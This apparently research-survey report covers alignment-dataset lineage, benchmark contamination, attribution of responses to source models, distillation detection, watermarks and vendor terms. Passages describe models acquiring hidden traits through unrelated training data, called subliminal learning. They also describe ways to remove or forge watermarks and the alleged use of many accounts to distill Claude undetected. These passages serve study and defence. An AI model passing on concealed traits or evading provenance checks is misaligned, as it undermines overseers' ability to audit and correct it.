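A group at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory built a graph for a different purpose. Li, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Roots*, wanted to know which alignment datasets descend from which, mainly in order to find duplicated and contaminated data. They used several language-model agents, each with its own task:

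1. The system confirms that a dataset exists on Hugging Face and works out when its creators released it.
2. One agent reads the dataset's description to find related papers, code repositories and blog posts. Others extract the relevant text.
3. Tracing agents identify the earlier datasets that the creators used, and ignore those mentioned only as comparisons or tests. For each source they record how the creators used it, the supporting evidence and a confidence level.
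4. Another agent merges duplicate names and discards impossible links, such as a source newer than the dataset built from it. People review the uncertain cases, and the process repeats for each source.

Starting from 83 popular datasets, the system found 430 datasets connected by 971 links. The instruction mixture for Tulu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), descends from eight earlier generations of datasets, so a condition may come from a dataset whose page the mixture's users never read.

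Clarifying the licenses of a few heavily reused datasets might solve much of the problem in mathematics. In the graph, one collection of competition problems feeds directly into 19 other datasets, and a set of school-level problems feeds into 14. For general conversation and instructions, the most reused dataset is FLAN, which feeds into only seven. Most general datasets draw on a wide range of sources that few others use, so clarifying a few licenses would help less there.

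The same source can also enter a dataset by more than one route. For example, open-instruct-v1 includes the Self-Instruct dataset directly and again through Alpaca. Li and colleagues measured a redundancy rate of 46.48%, counting only records whose instruction, input and output all matched exactly. Of the 83 starting datasets, 17 had rates above 1%. Duplication wastes training time and complicates licensing, because a developer who removes a restricted source may still have copies of its records from another source.

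*OpenDataArena* (2025), a platform for comparing alignment datasets, covers more than 120 of them and includes an interactive lineage explorer. Its team also reports finding redundancy by tracing sources. The platform comes from the same laboratory as *Tracing the Roots*, so it supports the method but is not an independent check. Its team chose datasets suited to training on example answers, and the 83 in *Tracing the Roots* are mostly of that kind too. Preference datasets may be reused differently.

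### Inherited benchmark questions

Researchers test models on benchmarks, which are published sets of questions. If those questions are in the training data, a model may get a high score without having become more capable. Li and colleagues found benchmark questions in 19 datasets. One of them, Caco-1.3M, contains 1,672 of the 4,406 problems (38%) in the mathematics benchmark Omni-MATH. The problems came from two earlier datasets that had included the benchmark, although Caco-1.3M's creators never added it themselves.

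UltraFeedback contains 811 of the 817 TruthfulQA questions. Cui and colleagues deliberately included the benchmark to teach models to be truthful. They removed 48 prompts that overlapped with the test sets they planned to use and advised other researchers to check UltraFeedback against their own benchmarks before training on it.

That advice is a condition on use, though not a legal one, and it was easily lost. In a Hugging Face thread titled *TruthfulQA contamination*, the user YodelJudo asked the developers of a model trained on the binarized copy whether they had filtered out the benchmark's questions. The thread mentions cleaned versions of the copy by Ai2 and by the data-labeling company Argilla.

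Djuhera and colleagues used TruthfulQA as one of the benchmarks in their comparison of preference datasets. Training on UltraFeedback raised a Llama model's TruthfulQA score from 46.8 to 50.3. Unless they used a cleaned version of UltraFeedback, the model had seen nearly all of the benchmark's questions in training, so the result was not a fair test. The overlap evidently gave no decisive advantage, since training on another dataset, TuluDPO, raised the score to 56.8.

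Lost warnings about benchmarks are easier to repair than lost license conditions, because anyone can compare a dataset with the published benchmark questions and delete the matches. Readers can't tell from a prompt's wording which license applied, so they can't pick out the prompts that came from non-commercial sources.

### What the graphs record and omit

NEXUS and *Tracing the Roots* record different things about the same kind of link, and a user checking licenses would need both.

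| Information | NEXUS | *Tracing the Roots* |
|---|---|---|
| License or terms of each source | Yes | No |
| Models that wrote or judged the data | Yes | No, only datasets |
| How the creators used the source | No | Yes |
| Confidence in each link | No | Yes |
| Which parts of a record came from the source | No | No |

*Tracing the Roots* would link UltraFeedback to its six prompt sources but not to GPT-4 or the other models, which produced most of its text and all of its judgments. NEXUS does include models, and about a quarter of the dependencies it found are software, models or online platforms.

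How a dataset's creators used a source matters because licenses mostly govern copying and adaptation. Li and colleagues distinguish five kinds of use, including copying records unchanged, rewriting the questions, and using old records as inspiration for new ones. Copying requires permission if someone holds copyright in the records. Rewriting may produce an adaptation, while a new question that only shares a topic with an old one probably needs no permission. But if the documentation says only that a dataset is "based on" another, the agents may record direct copying by default, so a cautious user would have to read the evidence for the link between them.

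Neither system records which parts of a dataset a later one reuses. HelpSteer2 takes prompts from ShareGPT but leaves out ChatGPT's responses, and a graph that only links the two datasets would look the same if HelpSteer2 had copied everything. NEXUS would count ShareGPT's score in full in both cases.

Both systems also depend on what creators disclose. Li and colleagues acknowledge that theirs cannot recover a source that a dataset's creators forgot to mention or chose to hide. UltraFeedback avoids this problem because its creators published the full list of sources and models. Had they disclosed less, the same dataset could have received a shorter graph and a better class.

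## If the record is missing, can the source of a response be recovered from its text?

Software can often identify which company's model wrote a response, especially for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It can rarely identify the version, and even a low error rate produces many false matches across thousands of responses.

A surviving record is better evidence than style, so a user of the binarized copy of UltraFeedback should first match it against the original. Style is useful when a dataset's creators never recorded which model wrote each response, or when a user doubts the record.

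### Recognizing a model's style

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, gave the same prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They collected 11,000 responses from each model, trained a classifier on 10,000 of them to name the source, and tested it on the rest. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Much of the signal is in the choice of words, since classifiers still reached 88.9% after the researchers shuffled the words in every response. ChatGPT favored "certainly" and "such as", while Claude favored "according to" and "based on".

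The source of a response can often be recovered even after another model rewrites it. When GPT-4o mini rewrote the responses, classifiers identified the source with 91.4% accuracy for paraphrases, 91.8% for translations into Chinese and 58.1% for one-paragraph summaries. But each classifier had trained on text rewritten in the same way. An auditor who doesn't know how someone altered a dataset can't train a classifier to match and should expect lower accuracy.

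The classifier also attributes every response to one of the models it was trained on, even if another model wrote it. When Sun and colleagues left Grok out of the training set, the classifier attributed 82.8% of Grok's responses to ChatGPT. UltraFeedback has responses from 17 models, so a five-way classifier would mislabel many of those responses.

Accuracy also falls as vendors release new versions. *Who's Behind the Text?* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trained classifiers on text from an old version of each of five model families, then tested them on newer versions. The paper's own method adapts a language model to each family's text and checks which adaptation best predicts a given response. It limits the influence of each token so a few unusual words can't decide the result.

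| Test texts | Method of Sun and colleagues | Method of Ko and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Same versions and kinds of text as in training | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| New kinds of text | 95.0% | 98.0% |
| Newer versions of the models | 72.0% | 84.3% |
| Both changes | 65.3% | 74.3% |

The strongest general-purpose models can now identify the source of some texts without special training. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, generated stories, news articles and opinion pieces with 34 models from 11 labs. They asked several leading models to name the source of each text, without giving them a list of candidates. The best, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, named the right lab for 99.8% of the texts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but for only 35.1% of those from the other eight labs. It named the exact model for 10.7% of all texts, and for one of the 1,792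 texts from models released in 2026.

Knowing the lab isn't always enough to determine which conditions apply. For example, OpenAI sells access to its GPT models under its terms of use but released the GPT-OSS models under Apache-2.0.

Some of the errors are also systematic. The three best detectors attributed at least 89% of the texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to Claude. Desai and colleagues consider this consistent with Anthropic's accusation that both companies trained on Claude's outputs. Whatever the cause, these detectors would attribute nearly all of a dataset of Kimi K3 responses to Claude, even if the dataset's creators had never used Claude.

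### How much a flag is worth

Suppose 2% of a dataset's 10,000 responses come from a model whose terms the user wants to avoid. A classifier catches 95% of those responses and wrongly flags 5% of the others.

| Source of response | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted model | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Other sources | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 680 | 9,320 | 10,000 |

Only 190 of the 680 flagged responses, or 28%, come from the restricted model. False alarms outnumber true cases because 49 times as many of the responses tested come from other sources. For 90% of the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.2%.

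The classifier is still useful for screening. Deleting everything it flags would reduce the restricted model's share from 2% to about 0.1%. Deletion removes more from preference data than from single responses, because losing either response in a pair also means losing the judgment between them. If the 10,000 responses form 5,000 pairs, the user could lose up to 680 pairs, or 14% of the dataset.

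An auditor might instead look at the total number of flags, but what it shows depends on the classifier's false positive rate for this particular dataset. If the rate is 5%, the classifier should flag about 500 responses when none are restricted, so 680 flags would be strong evidence that some are. But a rate of 6.8% would produce 680 flags even with no restricted responses, and the Kimi K3 result shows that the rate can be far higher than that for some sources. An auditor can reduce the risk of misreading the total by having the models named in the documentation answer the dataset's prompts and measuring how often the classifier wrongly flags those answers.

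### Tracing a model's teacher

A dataset's responses may come from a small open model whose developer trained it on a commercial model's outputs, a practice called distillation. Lineage graphs built from documentation will omit this link if the developer did not disclose it. Researchers have therefore tried to identify the commercial model (the "teacher") from the behavior of the small model (the "student").

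In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) trained copies of GPT-2, a small and old model, on the outputs of five possible teachers. Measuring how closely a student's text resembled each teacher's was almost useless for identifying the teacher. Grammar was more informative. A simple classifier trained on the 50 most common sequences of four parts of speech identified the teacher with 51% to 71% accuracy across seven datasets, compared with 20% by chance. The test assumed that the true teacher was one of the five candidates.

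Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, got much better results by comparing the student with an earlier version of itself. Their method works as follows:

1. The auditor collects responses from each candidate teacher to a set of public prompts.
2. For each response, the auditor measures how well the student predicts the text, and how well the earlier version does.
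3. The teacher whose text shows the largest improvement is the likeliest source.

In the main test, the method identified the correct teacher from ten candidates for all seven publicly released models, all known to have learned from DeepSeek-R1. In a controlled experiment, 32 training examples were enough to identify the teacher.

The method has two limits that matter for preference data. DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and when the researchers had only its final answers, accuracy fell to zero. Commercial vendors often hide their models' reasoning. The method also does not reliably detect when none of the candidates is the teacher. When the researchers removed the true teacher from the list and set the detection threshold without any examples from it, the test wrongly identified another model as the teacher in 5 of 19 cases. The researchers describe their findings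 about models with undisclosed teachers as preliminary.

Comparing two other studies shows how much the list of candidates matters. Ko and colleagues correctly identified the teachers of six distilled models when the only options were GPT, Claude and Gemini. With the same three options, their method attributed 85.2% of the texts by Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 to Claude. Desai and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.2 no list to choose from, and it correctly named Moonshot for 77% of Kimi K2.6 texts. Kimi K2.6 may resemble Claude more than it resembles GPT or Gemini and still have a recognizable style of its own.

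### Watermarks

A vendor can make attribution much more reliable by marking its model's text in advance. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next token from several likely ones. In a common kind of watermark, a secret key and the preceding few tokens determine a number R between 0 and 1 for each candidate. The system then chooses the candidate with the highest R^(1/p), where p is the probability the model gives that candidate. Each token still appears as often as it otherwise would, so readers don't notice the watermark.

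Anyone with the key can recompute R for every token in a text and add up −ln(1 − R). Unmarked text averages 1 per token, while marked text scores higher because the system favored large values of R. The distribution of scores for unmarked text is known, so the vendor can set the false positive rate in advance. At a rate of one in 100,000, the 9,800 unrestricted responses in the earlier example would produce about 0.1 false flags instead of 490, provided that none carries the mark. However, the method would miss more of the true cases, especially short responses.

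Watermarks can also leave traces in models trained on marked text. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) introduced a test for this effect, termed "radioactivity". According to *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025), which includes the study as a chapter, the test worked even when only 5% of the training text was watermarked. Chance alone would produce a result that strong less than once in 100,000 tries. The researchers found detection difficult without a watermark in the most realistic settings.

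*TextSeal* (Sander, Chang et al., 2026) extends the idea with a watermark from Meta that passes into student models and can also be located in individual passages of a mixed document. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) presents a mark designed to affect students more strongly for the same loss of text quality. The result most relevant to preference data is in *Radioactive Feedback* (2026), where a student acquired a detectable mark from an evaluator's numerical scores, without training on any text the evaluator wrote.

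Watermarks are likely to help with few existing preference datasets. UltraFeedback's responses date from 2023, before the major vendors adopted text watermarks. Anthropic announced in *How Claude's text watermark works* (August 2026) that future Claude models would mark their text to comply with the European Union's AI Act. The mark is weak in short passages, code and factual statements, where the model has few choices of wording, and a complete rewrite removes it. Each vendor has its own key, so a user would have to run a separate test for each. Anthropic plans to offer a detection service.

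A detected watermark can also mislead. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) showed that a student model can learn to produce text with its teacher's watermark. A response marked as Claude's may therefore come from a student model trained on Claude's outputs, or from someone imitating the watermark to damage Anthropic's reputation. The same study found that student models can lose the watermark after further training on ordinary text, so its absence doesn't show that a model wasn't trained on the teacher's outputs.

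### From a match to a breach of contract

Even if a vendor could match a response to its model with certainty, a contract claim would still require it to show who obtained the response, which terms that person had accepted, and that the later use broke those terms. The text of a response contains none of this information. For example, a researcher who collected ChatGPT conversations from ShareGPT may never have had an OpenAI account.

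Vendors can find better evidence in their own records. Rawat and colleagues note that companies detect distillation mainly through information about requests, such as patterns in their IP addresses. Anthropic's watermark can't replace these records because it doesn't identify the customer and, according to the company, has no bearing on ownership or on users' rights under its terms.

If a dataset's page credits every response to an open model but a classifier attributes a third of them to Claude, a user has good reason to ask the dataset's creators for the generation scripts or logs before relying on the license label. If the creators can't supply them, a cautious company may decide to use other data, a decision that requires much less certainty than accusing someone of a breach.

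### Traits that pass through unrelated data

The generator's identity also matters for safety, because a model can learn more from its training data than a reader can see in it. Cloud and colleagues reported a surprising example in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), they told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. The resulting data never mentioned cats, but a student model trained on it sometimes named the cat as its favorite animal and gave answers such as "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" The effect was reliable in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and the team also found it in a small open Qwen model.

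Cloud and colleagues found that traits transferred only when the teacher and student shared a base model, the pretrained model from which both were developed. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites later work that traced the transfer to a few positions in the text where teachers with different traits would choose different tokens. Removing those positions from training mostly stopped the transfer.

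Newer experiments disagree about whether the teacher and student must share a base model for traits to transfer. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), traits did not pass between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. After training on numbers from a cat-loving OLMo teacher, the Qwen student chose cats 1.2% of the time, compared with 2.0% before. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports transfer between models that differed in their starting weights, pretraining text, size or architecture. It also cites evidence that preferences can pass between model families through ordinary prose, even after filtering. Prose is closer to what a preference dataset contains than number sequences are. A shared base model probably makes transfer much more likely without being strictly necessary.

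Judge models may pass on traits too. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a student that learned only from its own outputs and a judge's scores acquired the judge's trait. The researchers detected no transfer when they built the judge on a different model. Their judge scored the student's new outputs throughout training. The judgments in a published preference dataset are fixed and usually concern other models' responses, so the effect may be weaker there.

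Reading or filtering the responses would not reliably reveal such a trait, but a developer can check whether the generators are related to the model being trained. If that model is a Llama 2 model, up to ten of UltraFeedback's 17 generators have the same base model or a close relative of it.

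## Whom do model vendors' terms bind?

A vendor's terms bind the customer who accepted them and, in most cases, probably nobody else. Someone who downloads a published dataset and trains a model on it has promised the vendor nothing, and neither has a company that uses the model. Both still face some risk in practice, because many organizations that train models also have accounts with the major vendors, and a vendor can close an account without going to court.

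### What the vendors forbid

Individuals who use ChatGPT accept OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), in force since January 1, 2026. They agree not to use output "to develop models that compete with OpenAI" and not to extract output automatically. Businesses and developers accept a separate services agreement. In its May 2025 version, OpenAI bars customers from using output to develop AI models that compete with its products and services, apart from a "Permitted Exception". The exception allows a customer to use output for two purposes:

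- developing models "primarily intended to categorize, classify, or organize data", such as classifiers, if the customer does not distribute them or offer them commercially to third parties
- fine-tuning or customizing models that OpenAI itself provides through its services

A newer online version took effect on January 1, 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes in companies' terms. OpenAI's edition for US government customers, which the General Services Administration approved on April 30, 2026, has the same ban and exception.

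The exception could matter for preference data because a reward model is close to a classifier. A developer who trains one on GPT-4's judgments and keeps it private can argue that the exception applies. Publishing the reward model would rule out that argument. Using it to train a chatbot might too, since OpenAI could say that GPT-4's output had helped develop a competing model. A developer who uses DPO trains the chatbot directly on the responses, so there is no classifier to which the exception could apply.

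Section D.4 of Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* bars customers from accessing the service to build a competing product or service, "including to train competing AI models", unless Anthropic expressly approves. Customers also may not "support any third party's attempt" to do so.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which the commercial terms incorporate, is broader. It bars anyone who submits inputs to Claude from using outputs to train an AI model without prior authorization, even if the model doesn't compete with Claude. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* lists the current version's effective date as November 12, 2026.

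Anthropic's customer help page, *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?*, doesn't quite fit that policy. The company allows training on outputs for models that don't compete, such as sentiment classifiers and summarization tools, but not for general-purpose chatbots or models for open-ended text generation. However, it also forbids "using Outputs as training targets for models", which is how a developer would normally train a sentiment classifier on Claude's labels. A developer who needs certainty would have to ask for written permission.

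Under Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024), customers agree not to use the services to develop models that compete with those services, such as the Gemini API or Google AI Studio. A 2025 version added a ban on replicating any component of the services, including the underlying data or models. According to ConductAtlas' *Gemini API Terms of Service*, the version in force in October 2026 dates from March 23 of that year and still bars developing competing models.

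| Terms | What the vendor restricts | What counts as competing | Who owns outputs | Helping a third party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, consumer terms | Using output | Models that compete with OpenAI; no definition | The user | Barred only for reverse engineering |
| OpenAI, services agreement | Using output | AI models that compete with OpenAI's products and services, minus the Permitted Exception | The customer | The customer may not let its own end users do it |
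| Anthropic, commercial terms | Accessing the service | A competing product or service, including AI models | The customer, but Anthropic transfers its own rights only if the customer complies | Barred |
| Anthropic, usage policy | Training on outputs | Irrelevant: the ban applies to any AI model | No rule | No separate rule for training |
| Google, Gemini API terms (2024) | Using the service | Models that compete with the services | Google claims no ownership | No ban, but the customer is responsible for use by anyone it shares content with |

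A customer can therefore own whatever rights exist in a response and still have promised not to train a competing model on it.

None of these clauses has an exception for research or non-commercial work, so the Data Provenance Initiative is only roughly right to count OpenAI's terms as a non-commercial license. Under the Permitted Exception, a retailer can profit from a private in-house classifier trained on GPT outputs, while a university that gives away a chatbot trained on the same outputs may be in breach.

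What counts as competing can also change as a vendor adds products, even if the wording of its terms stays the same. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, include rules for healthcare and financial products. A model for answering medical questions might not have competed with anything OpenAI sold in early 2023. If a vendor sued over such a model today, the court would have to decide whether to judge competition as of when the customer generated the text, when someone trained on it, or when they released the model.

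The terms change often. Google's *Additional Terms of Service archive* lists 15 superseded versions published between May 2023 and October 2025, about one every two months. OpenAI's early wording was less detailed than its current agreement. In March 2023, OpenAI (2023) simply barred customers from using "output from the Services" to develop competing models. By August, OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023) included the exception for private classifiers, and the November edition of OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023) kept it. For a dataset from that year, such as UltraFeedback, what its creators had agreed to could depend on the month they called GPT-4.

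### Which claims could reach whom

A vendor has four main ways to act against someone over training data. It can sue them for breach of contract, for inducing someone else's breach, or for unfair competition, which covers some dishonest or abusive business practices. It can also close their account. The table shows how these probably apply under American law. California law governs OpenAI's and Anthropic's business terms for customers outside Europe, except in OpenAI's agreement with the US government.

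| | Researcher who calls the API and publishes | Stranger who downloads and trains | Company that uses the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Possible | Unlikely, unless the stranger's own account terms apply | Unlikely |
| Inducing a breach | Not applicable to the researcher's own promise | Only if the stranger prompted the researcher | Only if the company commissioned the data |
| Unfair competition | Possible, but adds little | Weak | Weaker |
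| Loss of account | Likely to be the main risk | Possible, if the stranger has one | Possible, if the company has one |

### The researcher who publishes the dataset

A researcher who calls a model through its API (the interface programs use to send it requests) has accepted the vendor's terms. Whether publishing the responses breaks those terms depends on the vendor.

OpenAI's terms do not clearly prohibit a researcher from publishing responses, because posting them online is not obviously the same as using them to develop a model. The services agreement also prohibits customers from letting "End Users" develop competing models, but OpenAI defines end users as people who access the service under the customer's account or use an application the customer built on it. That definition does not cover a stranger who only downloads the dataset. The researcher takes a greater risk by training a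 chatbot to show that the dataset works, as dataset creators often do, because OpenAI could argue that the chatbot competes with its products even if the researcher gives it away.

Anthropic has a stronger case against publication because its customers also promise not to support anyone else's attempt at the conduct that section D.4 forbids. A researcher who releases Claude's responses as "training data for assistants" invites that conduct. The researcher might answer that supporting an attempt means helping a particular developer, not posting a file for everyone. Courts often resolve real ambiguity against the company that drafted a contract, but that rule would help the researcher less here because Anthropic's customers agree that neither side counts as the drafter. A researcher who published the same responses as the record of a benchmark test would have a better defense under D.4.

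Google's 2024 terms make customers responsible "for the use of that content by anyone you share it with". This clause is probably meant to disclaim Google's responsibility for what its customers do with generated text, though read broadly it would make a dataset's publisher answerable to Google for every model that others train on it.

Publishing output from some early-release models can itself breach the vendor's terms. Google's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* forbid customers to disclose a preview model's output to a third party without Google's written permission. Google exempts certain models, including Gemini 3 Flash, when customers use them on its enterprise platform. A researcher therefore needs to know which model generated the text and which Google service they obtained it through.

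Closing the account before publishing might not release a customer from the ban on developing competing models. OpenAI's services agreement does not list the ban among the provisions that survive termination, so a former customer could argue that it no longer applies. OpenAI could reply that the agreement also preserves duties already incurred. Anthropic's list omits its own ban, in section D.4, but includes any provision that must survive "to fulfill its essential purpose", and the ban plausibly qualifies.

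The sums at stake are probably small for an academic, even if, for example, an arbitrator finds that a researcher who spent $3,000 on model calls in the past year breached the terms.

- Under Anthropic's terms, the company cannot recover lost profits, and its damages cannot exceed the $3,000. The limit doesn't apply to the researcher's duty to cover certain claims that outsiders bring against Anthropic.
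- Under the services agreement, OpenAI can seek lost profits for a breach of the usage restrictions, but the same $3,000 limit applies unless the researcher acted with gross negligence or willful misconduct. OpenAI might say that a researcher who knew about the ban and ignored it did exactly that.
- Under the consumer terms, the limit on damages protects only OpenAI. A person who collected the responses through an individual ChatGPT account has no contractual limit on what they might owe.

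In every case the vendor must still prove its loss, which would be difficult if the dataset was one of dozens used to train a free model.

Losing the account is a more realistic threat. OpenAI may suspend a business customer that violates the agreement, and Anthropic may do the same for a breach of section D.4. If the researcher used a university's account, the university is the customer, and colleagues who had nothing to do with the dataset could lose access too. A vendor could also ask a court to order the researcher to take the dataset down, since both companies' arbitration clauses allow for such orders. The order would have little effect on copies others had already downloaded.

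The analysis may differ in Europe. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* contain the same ban on competing models, but the law of the user's home country governs them, and European consumer law lets courts set aside unfair terms. If a researcher used the service for business, California law would govern that use.

### The stranger who downloads it

Eric Hartford, a developer known for the open Dolphin models and datasets, argues that a vendor's contract with its customer does not bind others who later receive the data. Based on the wording of the terms, he is probably right about contract claims, because none of the clauses compared above requires customers to impose the same restriction on people who receive the outputs. Vendors could have written such a requirement.

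In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg*, the buyer had to accept the seller's terms to use the software, so the case does not easily help vendors bind people who never accepted their terms. A person who downloads a JSON file from Hugging Face has accepted nothing from OpenAI. A note on the dataset's page that "OpenAI's terms may apply" warns the person but doesn't create an agreement with OpenAI.

The answer could change if the publisher makes people click "I agree" before downloading, because the downloader then has a contract with the publisher. OpenAI could enforce that contract only if the parties meant to give it that right, which would depend on what the publisher wrote. OpenAI's services agreement gives no rights to the publisher's other users, because OpenAI and its customer agree that only they have rights under it.

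To sue a stranger to the contract for inducing a breach, a vendor would generally have to show that the stranger knew about the contract and deliberately acted to bring about the breach. Knowledge is easy to show when the dataset's page names GPT-4, but inducement is hard to show because the researcher had usually generated and published the data before the stranger found it. The vendor would have a stronger claim against a startup that pays a student to collect a million Claude responses. The startup helped cause the breach, and routing the work through someone else's account would look like an attempt to avoid the terms.

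An unfair competition claim, in which the vendor argues that the stranger is taking advantage of its expensive research, faces other obstacles. Using published material to compete is usually lawful, and federal copyright law overrides state claims that are effectively copyright claims. The vendor would need to show something more, such as deception.

A vendor's best argument against a company that didn't generate the data may be that the company accepted the vendor's terms for its own account. Suppose a company uses GPT models for customer service and separately trains a chatbot on GPT-4 responses from a public dataset. It has accepted OpenAI's ban on using "Output" this way, but the current services agreement defines "Output" as responses to input from the customer or its end users, and OpenAI adds that responses generated for other users are not the customer's output. The ban therefore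 arguably doesn't cover text that another customer generated. The March 2023 wording was less favorable to the company, because "output from the Services" could include anyone's output.

Google's ban is also unlikely to apply, since a company that downloads Gemini's responses isn't using Google's service to develop its model. Anthropic's usage policy is less clear. Its ban on training applies to "outputs" in general and doesn't limit them to the user's own. But the ban appears in a list of things people may not use Anthropic's products to do, and a company training on a downloaded file can argue that it used no Anthropic product to do so.

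Even if a company wins this argument, the vendor may still close its account. Anthropic may end the commercial agreement for any reason with 30 days' notice. OpenAI may close an individual's account if it decides that the person's use could harm OpenAI. Business customers have more protection under OpenAI's services agreement, which OpenAI can terminate early only if the customer fails to correct a material breach, becomes insolvent, or goes out of business.

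Dataset publishers disagree about what to tell downloaders. Bram Vanroy, who publishes Dutch-language models and datasets, moved his datasets from non-commercial licenses to Apache-2.0 in 2024. This lifted a restriction he had imposed himself, and it makes sense if vendor terms don't bind people who download his data.

The Data Provenance Initiative is more cautious and counts such data as restricted, though it calls the effect on third parties disputed. The "restricted" label is a reasonable warning for a company deciding what to investigate, but it can mislead someone who reads it as a legal finding. A more useful label would state that the dataset's creators accepted a vendor's restriction and leave open whether it applies to anyone else.

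### The company that uses the model

A company that builds a product on a finished model is one step further removed from the promise to the vendor, because it hasn't generated, published or trained on the responses. A claim against it for breach or inducement would probably fail unless it commissioned the data or the model. If it trains the model further on the original dataset, it is in the same position as a stranger to the contract who trains on that dataset.

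The HelpSteer2 team at NVIDIA nevertheless sees a legal risk for companies that train on commercial models' outputs. This is compatible with Hartford's view of the contract, which concerns whether the vendor would win. A large company also has to consider what a dispute would cost even if the vendor lost. NVIDIA has more to lose than a hobbyist because it does business with many of the companies whose terms are at issue.

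A company that isn't bound by a vendor's terms can still face liability through other contracts. A company that sells software often promises its buyers that it has the rights to everything in it. If a vendor later challenges the model, the buyers may have a claim against the company even though the vendor has none. OpenAI's services agreement binds a customer's successors, so a company that merges with the startup that generated a dataset may take over the startup's promise to OpenAI, along with liability for past breaches.

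The vendors' protections, too, cover only their customers. OpenAI agrees to cover API customers against claims that their use or distribution of output infringes someone's intellectual property, subject to exceptions such as output that the customer modified. Anthropic makes a similar promise for paid use that complies with its terms. Neither promise covers a stranger who trains on the published responses or a company that uses the resulting model. If a response in the dataset reproduces a newspaper article, they must handle any claim from the newspaper without the vendor's protection.

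### Covert accounts and open datasets

In the largest public dispute over these terms, Anthropic in February 2026 accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude through about 24,000 accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. The alleged conduct is quite unlike publishing a research dataset, and it involved more than 60 times as many exchanges as there are responses in UltraFeedback.

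If the accusation is correct, training on the outputs would be only one of several breaches. Anthropic's current usage policy also forbids using multiple accounts to avoid detection, using a different account to get around a ban, and accessing Claude from unsupported regions. A company that did these things would have agreed to the terms itself or arranged for someone else to agree to them and break them. The vendor's contract and inducement claims would then be much stronger than they are against a third party who only downloaded a file. Deception about who was using the accounts would also support a claim of unfair competition.

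UltraFeedback, by contrast, names GPT-4, and the researchers published what the model wrote, so anyone at OpenAI could see how they had used the service. They may still have broken a promise, since the clauses have no exception for openness, but they concealed nothing, and everyone who wanted the data could benefit from it.

A model's style can't reliably distinguish covert use of Claude from training on public datasets of Claude responses. Training on those datasets could give a model some of Claude's habits even if its developer never opened an account, so Kimi K3's resemblance to Claude doesn't by itself show covert use. The account records that could show it are mostly visible only to Anthropic.

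Critics of the accusation object that AI companies defend their own training on other people's work, often without permission, while condemning those who train on theirs. The companies can reply that the legal questions differ because a customer who clicked "accept" made a promise, while the author of a web page usually had no contract with the company that copied it. That reply is sound for contract law, but it doesn't address the complaint about fairness, since web authors had no opportunity to set terms that the companies would have had to accept.

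OpenAI's consumer terms contain a smaller version of the same imbalance. OpenAI may use individuals' conversations, including the model's responses, to improve its services unless users opt out, but they may not use those responses to develop a competing model. OpenAI does not train on business customers' content unless they agree.

No vendor appears to have sued the publisher of an open alignment dataset over these terms. This is only weak evidence that vendors consider such datasets a low priority. OpenAI and Anthropic send most contract disputes to arbitration, which is usually private, and account closures may leave no public trace. Vendors may also avoid testing the clauses against a sympathetic academic because they could lose.

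A vendor's silence does not amount to permission. Under its consumer terms, OpenAI can enforce a provision it has not enforced before, and Anthropic's terms have a similar rule. A publisher whose dataset has been online for three years without complaint can reasonably think a lawsuit unlikely, but could not rely on the delay alone as a defense.

Customers with enough bargaining power can negotiate what happens after a breach. In its terms for the US government, OpenAI kept the ban on competing models but gave up mandatory arbitration and the right to suspend service simply because a customer violated the agreement. A university could ask for similar protection, or for written approval to publish a particular dataset, but most researchers click to accept the standard terms.

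## Can anyone own or license a model's response?

In the United States, probably nobody owns the copyright in most of the responses in a preference dataset, because copyright requires a human author. A license label on the file therefore covers at most the human-written text and the choice and arrangement of the records. Under British law, the responses may have an owner. A vendor's contract can restrict how its customers use text that nobody owns, although US copyright law may limit such contracts.

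### The American authorship rule

Copyright covers a model's output only if a person decided enough of what it expresses, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025). That can happen when a person's own work is still perceptible in the output, or when a person creatively arranges or modifies the output. IPWatchdog's *Part Two* (2025) quotes the report's conclusion that, with current technology, "prompts alone do not provide sufficient human control" to make the user an author.

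The Office illustrated the point with a generated picture of a cat in a robe. According to the Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2*, the picture included what the user asked for, but the prompt did not determine the cat's breed, size, pose or expression, or the human hand that appeared. The Office also rejected the argument that repeatedly revising a prompt makes the user an author.

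The same reasoning applies to text. When a worker types "Write a polite email declining a wedding invitation", she sets the task, but the model generates nearly every word. If she pastes in her own draft and asks for spelling corrections, her sentences remain in the response, and she keeps whatever copyright she had in them.

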